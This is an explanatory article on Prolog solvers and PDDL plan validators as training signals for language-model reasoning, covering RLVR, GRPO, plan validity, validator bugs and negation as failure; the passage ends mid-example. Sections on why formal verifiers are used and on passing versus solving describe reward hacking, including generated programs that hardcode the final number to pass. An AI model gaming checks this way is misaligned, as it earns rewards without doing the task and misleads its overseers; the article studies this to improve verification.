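# Prolog solvers and plan validators as training signals for language-model reasoning: what they certify and what they miss

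## What are Prolog, plan validators and verifiable rewards?

A formal verifier is a program that uses fixed rules to decide whether an output meets a formally stated condition. Compilers, unit tests and proof checkers are examples. Researchers now use such programs to train language models. The model writes an answer, the verifier checks it, and the result influences how training updates the model. Two of these verifiers, Prolog interpreters and plan validators, come from the older, symbolic tradition of artificial intelligence. A Prolog interpreter runs programs made of facts and rules. A plan validator simulates a proposed sequence of actions and reports whether every action is allowed and whether the sequence ends at the goal. Neither tool accepts ordinary prose, so the model must write its answer in a formal language.

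### Prolog

According to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (Körner, Leuschel and colleagues, 2022), Prolog grew out of Alain Colmerauer's wish to write a complete question-answering system in logic, and its first version dates from 1972. A Prolog program consists of facts and rules, and a rule states that one thing holds if certain others do. The example below builds on two facts that *Arithmetic Reasoning with LLM* (Yang, Chen and Tam, 2024) uses to introduce the language. Weng earns 12 dollars an hour and has worked for 50 minutes. How much has she earned?

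```
earn(weng, 12).
work(weng, 50).
solve(X) :- earn(weng, R), work(weng, M), X is R * M / 60.
```

The first two lines are facts and the third is a rule. The symbol `:-` means "if", a comma between conditions means "and", and words that begin with a capital letter are variables. The names `earn` and `work` help a human reader, but the interpreter attaches no meaning to them, and a program that used `p` and `q` throughout would run just as well. A user poses a query, and the interpreter replies:

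```
?- solve(X).
X = 10.
```

To reach that answer, Prolog searches for values that make every condition in the rule true, here 12 for R and 50 for M. A query without variables gets a yes or no. *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2025) gives a minimal program in which `a` is a fact, `b` holds if `a` does, and `c` holds if `b` does, so the query `c` succeeds. Prolog's basic rules are Horn clauses, which have a single conclusion and cover only part of first-order predicate logic, so the paper's claim that Prolog fully implements that logic is too strong.

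A Prolog interpreter works as a verifier only when a script compares its output with a known answer. Much of the work on Prolog and language models therefore uses GSM8K, a collection of 8,792 grade-school word problems that come with answers.

### Plans and PDDL

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. The standard notation is the Planning Domain Definition Language, PDDL, which Drew McDermott released in 1998 and which Fox and Long (2011), in *PDDL2.1*, extended to cover time and numerical quantities. A PDDL task has two parts. The domain file describes the available actions, and the problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. Here is a cut-down version of an action from one of Fox and Long's examples, in which vehicles drive between European cities:

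```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?v - vehicle ?a ?b - location)
  :precondition (and (at ?v ?a) (accessible ?v ?a ?b))
  :effect (and (at ?v ?b) (not (at ?v ?a))))
```

The terms with question marks are parameters, which stand for particular vehicles and cities. A precondition is a fact that must hold before anyone may take the action: the vehicle has to be at `a`, and it must have a usable road from `a` to `b`. The effect places the vehicle at `b` and deletes the fact that it is at `a`. The deletion matters because a PDDL state is just a set of facts, and without it the vehicle would be in both cities at once. Verma, La and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, write the general rule as

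$$s_{i+1} = (s_i \setminus del(a_i)) \cup add(a_i)$$

In words: take the current facts, strike out those that the action deletes, and put in those that it adds.

In Fox and Long's problem file a truck starts in Rome and a car in Paris, and the goal is for them to change places. The truck has a direct road. The car has to go through Berlin, so a plan needs three actions:

```
(drive truck Rome Paris)
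(drive car Paris Berlin)
(drive car Berlin Rome)
```

A planner is a program that finds such a list. A plan validator only checks one, and the check is the same whether a planner, a person or a language model wrote the plan. The validator most used in planning research is VAL (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004), which was first built for the 2002 International Planning Competition and checked several thousand plans there. In its simplest form, VAL reports only that a plan has failed. With other settings, it lists the actions that failed or suggests which conditions would have to hold for the plan to succeed.

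### How a verdict reaches the model

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers use verdicts from Prolog solvers and plan validators to filter training data, to give the model written feedback for another attempt, or to supply a numerical reward. Each use affects the weights differently.

Filtering is the simplest method. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had a model write out its reasoning and a final answer for each question in a dataset, discarded every attempt whose answer was wrong, trained the model on the rest, and repeated the cycle until performance levelled off. The training step was ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights to make the example text more probable, so the discarded attempts had no effect on the weights. Yang and colleagues built a Prolog dataset in a similar way. GPT-4 wrote a program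 for each GSM8K problem, and they repaired some faulty programs by hand until every program in the collection returned the right number.

Written feedback from a verifier is added to the model's prompt, and the model tries again. This alone doesn't change the model's weights, so the next conversation starts without the feedback. In some tests, Mellgren and colleagues let a model call Prolog up to 20 times on one problem and returned its syntax errors, unbound variables and timeouts. Verma and colleagues used feedback in training. They checked each step of their model's plans with VAL, then updated the weights using those steps and VAL's comments, which either gave only a verdict of "valid" or "invalid" or described what had gone wrong. They then trained the model again on whole plans, with a verdict for each.

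The numerical reward belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and shifts toward what scored well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a second model that has learned to predict human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced that second model with a checking function and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, RLVR. The quantity that training tries to make as large as possible is, on average over prompts and answers,

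$$v(x,y) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(y|x) \,\|\, \pi_{ref}(y|x)\right]$$

Here v(x, y) is the verifier's score for answer y to prompt x. The KL term measures how far the model's output probabilities differ from those of a reference copy, and β controls how strongly that difference is penalized.

Filtering and rewards are closely related. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes several training methods with one formula, in which a coefficient sets how much each update raises or lowers the probability of an output. Plain imitation gives every example a coefficient of 1. A filter gives 1 to outputs that passed and 0 to those that failed, and Zelikman and colleagues likewise show that their filter is equivalent to a reward of 1 or 0. Reinforcement learning can also use a negative coefficient, which makes a failed answer less likely instead of leaving it unused.

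### GRPO, with a worked example

Both the Prolog study by Mellgren and colleagues and that of Pennino, Raimondi and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning to Code*, use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* introduced it as a cheaper alternative to Proximal Policy Optimization, which typically needs an additional network, about as large as the language model itself, to estimate what score to expect. GRPO takes its estimate from the model's other answers to the same prompt. The model writes a group of G answers, the verifier gives them rewards r₁ to r_G, and each answer receives an "advantage":

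$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Clipping limits the size of each update.

Suppose the model writes four programs for the problem about Weng, and only the first and fourth return 10. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1, and their mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. (This standard deviation divides by the number of answers; the other common convention divides by one less, which gives advantages of about ±0.87.) In this outcome-only form of GRPO, every token, or word fragment, in an answer gets the same advantage, so if a muddled explanation precedes a program that returns 10, the update reinforces both.

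If all four programs fail, the mean is 0 and each reward equals it, so every numerator in the formula is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so the version of GRPO in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. All four advantages are then 0, and the verdicts provide no training signal. The advantages are also 0 when all four programs succeed.

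On hard problems, all the answers in a group usually fail. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses groups of sixteen, and a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries will fail all sixteen about 85% of the time. If one of the sixteen succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9, while each failure gets about −0.26. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

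### Getting the first successes

A model cannot start learning from a reward of 1 or 0 if it never succeeds. This problem is severe with Prolog because language models' training text contains little of it. The smallest model Pennino and colleagues trained, with half a billion parameters, scored 0.00 until they added one worked example to its prompt.

One common remedy is to fine-tune the model on correct examples before reinforcement learning begins. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) notes that some supervised updates can also continue alongside the rewards to steady the training. Zelikman and colleagues had the same problem with filtering, since their model stopped improving once it solved no new problems. They showed it the correct answer to each problem it had missed, asked it to write reasoning that led there, and then trained it on that reasoning with the hint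 removed. This produces examples for hard problems, but the reasoning in them was written to justify an answer the model already had.

Supervised training before reinforcement learning is not always necessary. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a model, R1-Zero, that went straight from general pretraining to reinforcement learning. But the model could already solve 15.6% of the problems in AIME, a mathematics competition, before reinforcement learning began, so it produced some correct answers to reward. The later R1 model was first trained on thousands of supervised examples, mainly to make its reasoning readable.

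Partial credit is the other remedy. Pennino and colleagues gave 0.125 for each required tag in the output and 0.5 for an exact match with the template. The program itself earned 1 if it returned the right answer, −1 if it ran but returned a wrong one, and −0.5 if it was malformed and could not run. Failed answers in a group can then get different rewards. If four wrong answers have equal marks for format, and two are malformed while two run but return a wrong number, the formula above gives the malformed programs +1 and the running ones −1. This seems to conflict with the stated aim of favouring runnable code early in training. Partial credit can provide a training signal when every answer in a group fails, but it pulls the model toward whatever the designer chose to score.

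Some researchers also score intermediate steps. *Guided by Trajectories* (2026), a paper on models that call tools while they reason, argues that rewards for the final outcome alone are very sparse and do little to constrain the steps leading to it.

### Why researchers want formal verifiers

A rule can grade far more answers than people could sensibly grade by hand. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. Pennino and colleagues allowed their interpreter at most five seconds per program. A formal verifier also gives the same verdict each time it checks the same plan and files under the same settings, which human graders and language models do not reliably do.

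The interpreter runs only the code, so a confident explanation cannot raise a wrong program's score. A learned reward model scores text, and training may produce text that scores well without being correct. The DeepSeek team found learned reward models open to reward hacking, in which the model being trained earns the reward in a way that defeats its purpose, so it did not use them for its reasoning tasks.

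The check used in RLVR can reject a correct output as well as accept an incorrect one, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the second error is the only failure mode left. Yang and colleagues had to limit their evaluation to problems with whole-number answers because the software connecting Python to Prolog could not handle decimals. During training, the same fault could deny the reward to a correct answer.

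### Passing, solving and reasoning

A report that a model "solved" 90% of its problems under a formal verifier can mean that its outputs passed the check, that they solved the problems as originally posed, or that the model reasoned soundly. The two examples above show that these are separate claims.

Suppose a model handles Weng's wages by subtracting her 50 minutes from the 60 in an hour:

```
solve(X) :- X is 60 - 50.
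```

The interpreter returns 10, which matches the answer on file, so the script gives a reward of 1. The answer is correct, but the reasoning is wrong. If Weng had worked for 40 minutes, the same method would have given her 20 dollars instead of the correct 8. Pennino and colleagues show generated programs that skip the calculation and just contain the final number.

With plans, the gap can arise earlier, in the formalization, which translates the original problem into PDDL. The `drive` action above leaves out fuel. In Fox and Long's full version, every drive uses one level of fuel, and the car's full tank lasts two drives. If the goal is changed so that the car must reach Madrid, the plan Paris, Berlin, Rome, Madrid passes against the simplified domain file, but the car in the full version would run out of fuel in Rome. VAL would have made no mistake, because it certifies a plan relative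 to the files it receives. Conversely, a model can understand a problem perfectly and lose the reward because its Prolog program lacks a full stop.

The verifier's record shows whether an output passed. Checking whether the output solved the original problem requires comparing the formalization with the original problem statement, or the output with an independently known answer. Checking whether the reasoning was sound requires examining the intermediate steps, or changing the numbers in the problem to see whether the method still works.

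## What does a plan validator certify?

A plan validator certifies that one plan is valid for one domain file and one problem file. The definition of "valid" is short enough to check by hand on a small example, and it explains most of the limits on what a validator can certify.

### The definition of a valid plan

A classical planning task, the simplest kind, has four parts, which Verma and colleagues write as ⟨P, A, s₀, G⟩. P is the set of facts that can be true or false, A is the set of actions, s₀ is the initial state and G is the goal. Each action a has preconditions pre(a), a set add(a) of facts it adds and a set del(a) of facts it deletes. Any fact not in the current state counts as false. An action's deletions take effect before its additions, so a fact that it both deletes and adds is true afterwards.

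Howey and colleagues define validity in two stages. A plan is executable if the preconditions of each action hold when its turn comes. It is valid if it is executable and the goal holds in the final state. For a classical plan a₁, …, aₙ whose preconditions and goal are plain lists of facts, this means that for every i from 1 to n

$$pre(a_i) \subseteq s_{i-1}, \qquad s_i = (s_{i-1} \setminus del(a_i)) \cup add(a_i)$$

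and that G ⊆ sₙ. Classical actions have certain effects, so the initial state and the plan together fix every later state. The validator computes a single chain of n + 1 states and never has to search. It tests the goal only at the end of the chain, which means that a plan that reaches the goal and then undoes it is invalid.

### From text to verdict

A validator first parses the files, and a missing bracket can end the check there. The documentation of *VAL.js*, a package for calling VAL from JavaScript, shows a typical syntax error with its line number and a typical warning about a PDDL feature that the file did not declare.

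A validator next checks the declarations. *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) describes one that requires every action to have a unique name, every predicate to have a declaration, and every object to have a suitable type. It applies the same type rules to the plan. In the driving example, `(drive Rome truck Paris)` names a real action and real objects, but Rome is not a vehicle, so the action fails in any state. The validator tests an action's preconditions and updates the state only if the action's arguments are acceptable.

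The blocks world, a standard test domain in which a robot hand moves one block at a time, shows the rest of the procedure. Pallagani, Muppasani and colleagues (2022), in *Plansformer*, who trained a language model to write plans, use four actions for it:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up x | clear x, ontable x, handempty | holding x | clear x, ontable x, handempty |
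| put-down x | holding x | clear x, ontable x, handempty | holding x |
| stack x y | holding x, clear y | on x y, clear x, handempty | holding x, clear y |
| unstack x y | on x y, clear x, handempty | holding x, clear y | on x y, clear x, handempty |

This task comes from *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025). A red block sits on a blue one, a yellow block is next to them on the table, and the user wants the red and blue blocks reversed. The goal is a single fact, `on blue red`. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it. The table below follows three plans and leaves out `ontable yellow` and `clear yellow`, which stay true throughout.

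| Plan | Action | Facts after the action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | (start) | on red blue, ontable blue, clear red, handempty | |
| A | unstack red blue | holding red, clear blue, ontable blue | allowed |
| A | put-down red | ontable red, clear red, ontable blue, clear blue, handempty | allowed |
| A | pick-up blue | holding blue, ontable red, clear red | allowed |
| A | stack blue red | on blue red, clear blue, ontable red, handempty | allowed; goal holds, **valid** |
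| B | unstack red blue | holding red, clear blue, ontable blue | allowed |
| B | pick-up blue | none | **error:** precondition `handempty` is false |
| C | unstack red blue | holding red, clear blue, ontable blue | allowed |
| C | put-down red | ontable red, clear red, ontable blue, clear blue, handempty | allowed; **error:** goal `on blue red` is false |

Plan B fails before `stack blue red` because the hand is still holding the red block when it is supposed to pick up the blue one. Every step of Plan C can be executed, but the plan ends before reaching the goal.

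VAL can add repair advice to such errors. For plan B, it would advise making `handempty` true at the second step, and for plan C, making `on blue red` true at the end. If a precondition joins several facts with "and", the advice lists only the unmet ones. If it joins them with "or", the advice is to satisfy at least one. The advice does not name an action that would make the fact true, such as `put-down red` for plan B. Howey and colleagues explain that working out a full repair can be as hard as planning itself in the worst case.

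Plan C would pass if the goal were to have all three blocks on the table, which is one of the variations that Huang and colleagues apply to this task. Several plans can also be valid for the same files. Setting the red block on the yellow one instead of the table, then placing the blue block on top, makes `on blue red` true as well. Huang and Zhang (2024), in *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, ran VAL on their models' plans because comparing each plan with a stored answer would have marked some correct plans as wrong.

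### Why checking is cheaper than planning

For each action in a classical plan, the validator checks its preconditions, removes some facts and adds others. If the actions stay the same size, a plan twice as long takes about twice as much work to validate. The running time is polynomial in the length of the plan and the size of the files.

Finding a plan is, in general, much harder than checking one. Verma and colleagues cite Tom Bylander's 1991 result that classical planning is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the input size, with no limit on time. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PSPACE-complete problem, and most complexity theorists believe none exists.

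Planning is difficult because of the number of possible states. Three blocks can stand on a table in 13 arrangements, and ten blocks in 58,941,091. A planner may have to search a large part of such a space, whereas a validator computes only 21 states to check a 20-step plan. But PSPACE-completeness describes the worst case over all domains. In the blocks world, a planner can easily find a plan by putting every block on the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up, though finding the shortest plan is hard.

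Even if the time to check a plan is polynomial in the plan's length, the check can still be slow, because some tasks have only very long plans. The Tower of Hanoi with n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. With 20 disks, the files describing the puzzle are still small, but the validator has to simulate at least 1,048,575 moves.

### Is it the shortest plan?

If plan A ended by picking up the yellow block and putting it down again, it would have six actions and would still pass. Verma and colleagues call a plan optimal if no shorter one reaches the goal, and satisficing if it reaches the goal with more actions than necessary. They train their model for satisficing plans because optimal ones are considerably harder to produce. A validator can count the actions, or add up their costs if the domain file assigns any. It can't certify that the total is minimal, because that depends on every other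 possible plan and the validator simulates only one.

Plan A has four actions, and no shorter plan reaches the goal. Only `stack blue red` adds the goal fact, and the hand must be holding the blue block first. The hand can take the blue block only when that block is clear, so `unstack red blue` has to come earlier. The hand then holds the red block and must release it before taking the blue one. Any valid plan therefore needs at least four actions.

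On larger tasks, researchers usually get the minimum plan cost from a planner that guarantees it. Pallagani and colleagues write that VAL checks both validity and optimality, but Howey and colleagues describe no optimality test in VAL. The planner Fast Downward produced the optimal reference plans in *Plansformer* using A* search, which finds a minimum-cost plan if it never overestimates the remaining cost. For the Tower of Hanoi, the paper reports that 97% of the model's plans were valid and 95% of those were optimal. The second figure depends on Fast Downward's guarantee, which VAL did not check.

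A fault in the planner can undermine such a guarantee. Some planners turn the question "is there a plan with k steps?" into a logical formula and pass it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make the formula true. Trying k = 1, 2, 3, ... gives the shortest plan if every "no" is correct. Abdulaziz and Kurz, in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, found that a state-of-the-art planner of this kind sometimes wrongly reports that no plan of a certain length exists. Such an error could make the planner present a five-step plan as the shortest when four steps would do. VAL would correctly pass the five-step plan, since the plan is valid.

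### Can a failed plan show that a task is impossible?

However many plans a validator rejects, the task may still be solvable, because another plan might succeed. Plans B and C failed, for example, but plan A solves the same task. Some tasks do have no solution, such as the one Huang and colleagues create by adding a rule to the blocks task that no stack may ever be more than one block high, which makes the goal impossible.

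One can prove that a task is unsolvable by finding a property that holds in the initial state, that every action preserves, and that no goal state has. Suppose the goal in the blocks task were to hold the red and blue blocks at the same time. In the initial state, exactly one of these four facts is true: `handempty`, `holding red`, `holding blue`, `holding yellow`. Picking up or unstacking a block requires `handempty` and replaces it with one of the `holding` facts. Putting down or stacking a block does the reverse. So exactly one of the four facts is true in every state the robot can reach. The goal requires two of them to be true, so no plan can achieve it.

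A planner can write an argument of this kind as a certificate for a separate program to check. The certificate has to describe the states compactly, because a list of them could be exponentially long. *Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning* presents a checker for a certificate system that Salomé Eriksson introduced in a 2019 doctoral thesis. The checker was written and proved correct in Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) addresses the corresponding problem for tasks whose actions take time.

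Proofs of unsolvability can also show that a plan is optimal. Suppose we add a counter to the blocks task that allows at most three actions. If a certificate proves that the new task is unsolvable, and a validator passes plan A on the original task, then four actions is the minimum.

### Facts and wishes missing from the files

A validator cannot detect factual errors in a domain file, such as the fuel missing from the driving example. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues had GPT-4 write domain files. They used VAL's checking tool to find basic syntax errors and relied mainly on people to notice factual ones, such as a missing effect.

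A validator also can't check what the user wants unless the files specify it. The valid plan that puts the red block on the yellow one leaves the yellow block at the bottom of a tower. A user who wanted the yellow block left alone would object, but the problem file doesn't forbid it. Huang and colleagues add another rule that whoever moves the red block must move the yellow one immediately after. Plan A breaks this rule but still passes against the original files. A plan that follows the rule takes six actions, with `pick-up yellow` and `put-down yellow` in the middle.

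VAL can enforce such a rule once someone has written it into the files, as Huang and colleagues did by hand for the constraints in their benchmark. Encoding a rule can take more than adding a line. PDDL3, a later version of the language, has syntax for constraints, but Huang and colleagues note that this syntax alone cannot express rules about actions. One solution is to add a new fact to the domain, such as one recording that the red block has just moved.

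### Faults in VAL

Howey and colleagues wanted VAL to give planning researchers a shared interpretation of PDDL. They argue that few people read the language's full formal definition, and that a proof that a planner is sound holds only for its authors' own version of that definition. Many projects therefore rely on the verdicts of this one program, which has had bugs.

The most serious bug that Abdulaziz and Lammich report made VAL accept invalid plans. For example, an action that required `(P OA OB)` could go ahead when the state contained only `(P O AOB)`. The two facts are identical once the spaces are removed, which suggests that VAL was comparing the joined names. If so, naming blocks `b` and `bb` would be unsafe, because `(on b bb)` and `(on bb b)` would look identical. Names like `b1`, `b2` and `b12` would be safe, because each contains the letter b only once, at its start.

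VAL also sometimes rejected a valid plan that contained an action without preconditions, and it crashed on some inputs. Abdulaziz and Lammich ran three validators on plans that Fast Downward had produced for 27 domains, most of them from past planning competitions. INVAL, one of the three, accepted 1,374 plans. VAL accepted 111 fewer, which is also the number of times it crashed. The crashes affected about 8% of the plans and were concentrated in seven domains. A training script that treated them as failures would have penalized correct plans. The bug that confused different facts did not appear in these tests. Abdulaziz and Lammich found it on examples outside the competition benchmarks, and they reported all the bugs to the developers.

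Patrik Haslum wrote INVAL (the Independent PDDL plan Validator) to complement VAL. Its documentation recommends comparing the two validators' verdicts. If they agree, a user can be more confident in the result. If they disagree, one of them has a flaw or the PDDL specification is ambiguous. For example, PDDL's grammar allows a new type to have a choice of several parent types, and validators interpret such declarations differently. INVAL also has faults, such as never finishing when its type checker is on and the types in a domain refer to each other in a circle.

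### A validator with a proof

Abdulaziz and Lammich built their validator with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They first defined a valid plan in logic, without regard to speed. This definition is much shorter than the corresponding code in VAL. By their count, which they call only indicative, the rule for applying an action takes 3 lines in Isabelle and 75 in VAL. To check the definition, they then proved some results about it, for instance that a well-typed plan never leads to a malformed state.

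The program that does the checking is a separate, faster version, and the main theorem connects the two. For every problem P and plan π,

$$\text{check\_plan}(P, \pi)\ \text{accepts} \iff P\ \text{is well-formed and}\ \pi\ \text{is valid for}\ P$$

Within the theorem's scope, the checker accepts a plan if and only if the plan is valid. Its running times were comparable to VAL's on most domains and much shorter than INVAL's.

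Users still have to trust the parser that turns the text of the files into P and π, and the command-line program that displays the result, because Abdulaziz and Lammich did not verify either. Users also have to trust that the definition captures what PDDL means and that Isabelle is sound. In the tests, the three validators differed on one file because they interpret PDDL differently. VAL and INVAL allow a type declaration with an empty list of objects, while the verified validator follows a published grammar that requires at least one object.

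The proof covers only part of PDDL. It includes types, negation, "or" in preconditions, and action costs, which Abdulaziz and Lammich say is enough for the vast majority of competition benchmarks. It leaves out actions with a duration. *PDDL Plan Validator*, a page of verified planning tools, lists later work on such actions by Abdulaziz and Koller (2022).

### Time and changing quantities

Validation becomes harder when quantities such as fuel change continuously. Howey and Long (2003), in *Validating plans with continuous effects*, use a generator that holds 60 units of fuel, burns one unit per unit of time and has to run for 100. Two tanks hold 25 further units each, and fuel flows out of a tank quickly at first and then more slowly. In one plan, the first tank starts to drain when the generator has run for five units of time and has 55 units left. While that tank drains, the fuel in the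 generator is

$$V(t) = 55 + t - 0.04t^2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 25$$

The generator holds 55 units at the start and end of this period, well below its capacity, but the level rises to 61.25 at t = 12.5 and the generator overflows. A validator that tested only the start and end of each action would pass this plan. VAL instead checks for every moment when the level crosses the limit, by finding the roots of a polynomial.

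This works only for some kinds of change. *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1* (Howey and Long, 2003) reports that early in 2003 VAL could guarantee a correct result only if all the changes were linear, or if they were polynomial and no condition involved a polynomial of degree higher than two. By 2004 it also handled certain exponential functions, which the team needed to model the battery of the Mars lander Beagle 2. The team was testing numerical approximations for some equations that it could not solve exactly.

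Rounding is also a problem because plans state times as decimals. An action that must happen at exactly √2 can only be approximated, for example as 1.414, and a validator requiring exact equality would reject any such approximation. Numerical conditions therefore need a tolerance. Howey and Long acknowledge that the verdict cannot be more accurate than the arithmetic behind it. In their example, the first tank can start draining at time 7.25 at the earliest, and the fuel then peaks at exactly 60 units, so a tiny rounding error could make the validator reject the plan. They consider such a plan fragile anyway, since no real machine keeps time perfectly.

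Much of the work with language models avoids these difficulties by using classical tasks. Verma and colleagues, for example, exclude actions with durations, so in their experiments VAL only has to check whether facts are present or absent.

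## What does a successful Prolog run certify?

A plan validator usually checks a model's plan against files that the model did not write. In most work with Prolog, the model writes the facts and rules itself, so a successful run shows only that an answer follows from what the model wrote. Even this needs qualifying, because Prolog's search differs from logical deduction in several ways.

### How Prolog searches for an answer

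The program below lists three flights and defines what it means to reach one city from another, either directly or by changing planes.

```
flight(vancouver, seattle).
flight(vancouver, toronto).
flight(toronto, paris).
reach(X, Y) :- flight(X, Y).
reach(X, Y) :- flight(X, Z), reach(Z, Y).
```

When a user enters the query `reach(vancouver, paris)`, Prolog treats it as a goal to prove. It looks for a fact, or the left-hand side of a rule, that becomes identical to the goal once the variables have suitable values. This matching is called unification. The goal unifies with `reach(X, Y)` if X is `vancouver` and Y is `paris`. Variables can appear on either side of the match and inside nested terms, so a single definition can often run in several directions. Körner and colleagues count a system as Prolog only if the same two-line definition of `append` can both join two lists and split a list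 into its possible parts.

Blackburn, Bos and Striegnitz (2003), in *Proof Search*, set out the order in which Prolog works. It tries facts and rules from top to bottom. When a rule matches, Prolog replaces the goal with the rule's conditions and tries to prove those from left to right. It pursues one line of attempts to the end before starting another, which makes this a depth-first search. If a goal matches nothing, Prolog goes back to the last point where it had an untried option, undoes the variable values it has set since then, and takes the next option. This is backtracking. For the query about Paris, the search runs as follows:

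| Goals left to prove | What Prolog does |
|---|---|
| `reach(vancouver, paris)` | applies the upper `reach` rule |
| `flight(vancouver, paris)` | finds no match; backtracks and applies the lower rule |
| `flight(vancouver, Z), reach(Z, paris)` | matches the top fact, so Z = `seattle` |
| `reach(seattle, paris)` | fails with both rules, as no flight leaves Seattle; backtracks |
| `flight(vancouver, Z), reach(Z, paris)` | matches the next fact, so Z = `toronto` |
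| `reach(toronto, paris)` | applies the upper rule |
| `flight(toronto, paris)` | matches a fact; no goals remain, so the query succeeds |

The successful steps form a proof that Paris is reachable from Vancouver, since Vancouver has a flight to Toronto and Toronto has one to Paris. Logicians call the inference rule SLD-resolution. It is sound, meaning every answer it derives follows logically from the program. It is also complete, meaning a derivation exists for every answer that follows, though a depth-first search may not find it.

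Arithmetic needs a separate mechanism, because unification doesn't calculate. The goal `X = 3 * 4` gives X the value `3*4`, an unevaluated expression, and a script that checks for the number 12 would reject it. The built-in `is` calculates, but every variable to its right must already have a value. A program with the right formula can therefore stop with an error because the `is` condition comes before the conditions that give its variables values.

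### Horn clauses and first-order logic

Endriss (2007), in *Logic and Prolog*, shows how to translate "pure" Prolog, which has no cuts, negation or built-ins with side effects, into logic. The rule `B :- A1, ..., An` becomes

$$A_1 \land \dots \land A_n \rightarrow B \quad \equiv \quad \neg A_1 \lor \dots \lor \neg A_n \lor B$$

The version on the right is a Horn clause, a set of alternatives joined by "or" of which at most one is not negated.

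Many ordinary statements don't fit this form. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) describes a database in which everyone is in one of two cities, B or V. The statement "this person is in B or in V" has two alternatives, neither negated, so it is not a Horn clause. If the database contains nothing else about a person called c, the right answer to "Where is c?" is "in B or in V". Pure Prolog can't express the premise, so it can't derive that answer.

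Pure Prolog also has no direct way to state that something exists. A variable in a fact stands for everything, so `male(X).` means that everything is male, as the University of York's teaching page *Horn Clause Logic* points out. Suppose a model wrote `flight(seattle, X).` to record that some flight leaves Seattle. The fact would instead mean that Seattle has a flight to every city. The query about Paris would still succeed, now by way of Seattle, and the output would not reveal the mistake.

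Because of such gaps, pure Prolog is less expressive than the first-order logic that Mellgren and colleagues attribute to it. The gaps limit what a program can state but not what it can compute, since Apt shows in a survey of the theory that logic programs can compute every recursive function, which covers everything an ordinary programming language can compute. Practical Prolog systems also add negation and other logical operators, but these depend on how the search proceeds and can behave differently from their counterparts in logic.

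### When "not provable" is not "false"

Consider a problem that a model might have to translate into Prolog. Maria and Tom are coming to dinner, and Maria is allergic to nuts. Who can safely eat the nut cake? A natural translation is:

```
guest(maria).
guest(tom).
allergic(maria).
can_eat(X) :- guest(X), \+ allergic(X).
```

The symbol `\+` means "not provable". For the query `can_eat(X)`, Prolog returns `X = tom`. But the problem gives no information about whether Tom has an allergy, so the correct answer is "unknown". Prolog failed to prove that Tom is allergic, and the program treated that failure as proof that he isn't. Even without `\+`, the output can encourage the same mistake, because SWI-Prolog, which both Mellgren and colleagues and Pennino and colleagues use, answers the query `allergic(tom)` with `false`.

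The step from "not provable" to "false" requires what Reiter named the closed-world assumption, that any fact neither in a database nor derivable from it is false. His main example is an airline timetable. If it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, a traveller can conclude that there is no such flight. The assumption also keeps databases short. In Reiter's example of a school with four teachers and three students, four facts record who teaches whom, and without the assumption the database would need eight more to record who does not. But the assumption is safe only if the database is complete, as a timetable is, and the dinner problem does not meet that condition.

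Prolog implements a more limited version, called negation as failure, which infers "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, described this rule and justified it by reading the database as a set of complete definitions. In the dinner example, the fact `allergic(maria)` would then mean that a person is allergic if and only if that person is Maria. Under this stronger reading, if Tom and Maria are different people, it follows that Tom has no allergy. But nobody said that the list of allergies was complete, so the inference isn't valid for the original problem.

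One practical reason for Clark's rule is that no general method can decide, for every program, whether a goal lacks a proof. Apt therefore rejects the closed-world assumption as an inference rule and studies negation as failure as an alternative that a computer can apply. Prolog concludes "not P" only after a search for P has ended in failure, so evaluating `\+ P` never finishes if that search runs forever.

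Negation as failure also allows a new fact to remove a conclusion, which cannot happen in pure Horn-clause logic. For example, adding `allergic(tom)` removes the conclusion that Tom can eat the cake. The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* calls such reasoning non-monotonic and says it is useful for defaults, which are rules that apply unless something is known to the contrary. But when a language model writes the program, omitting a fact given in the problem can add a conclusion as well as remove one.

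The order of conditions matters too. Suppose the last rule were

```
can_eat(X) :- \+ allergic(X), guest(X).
```

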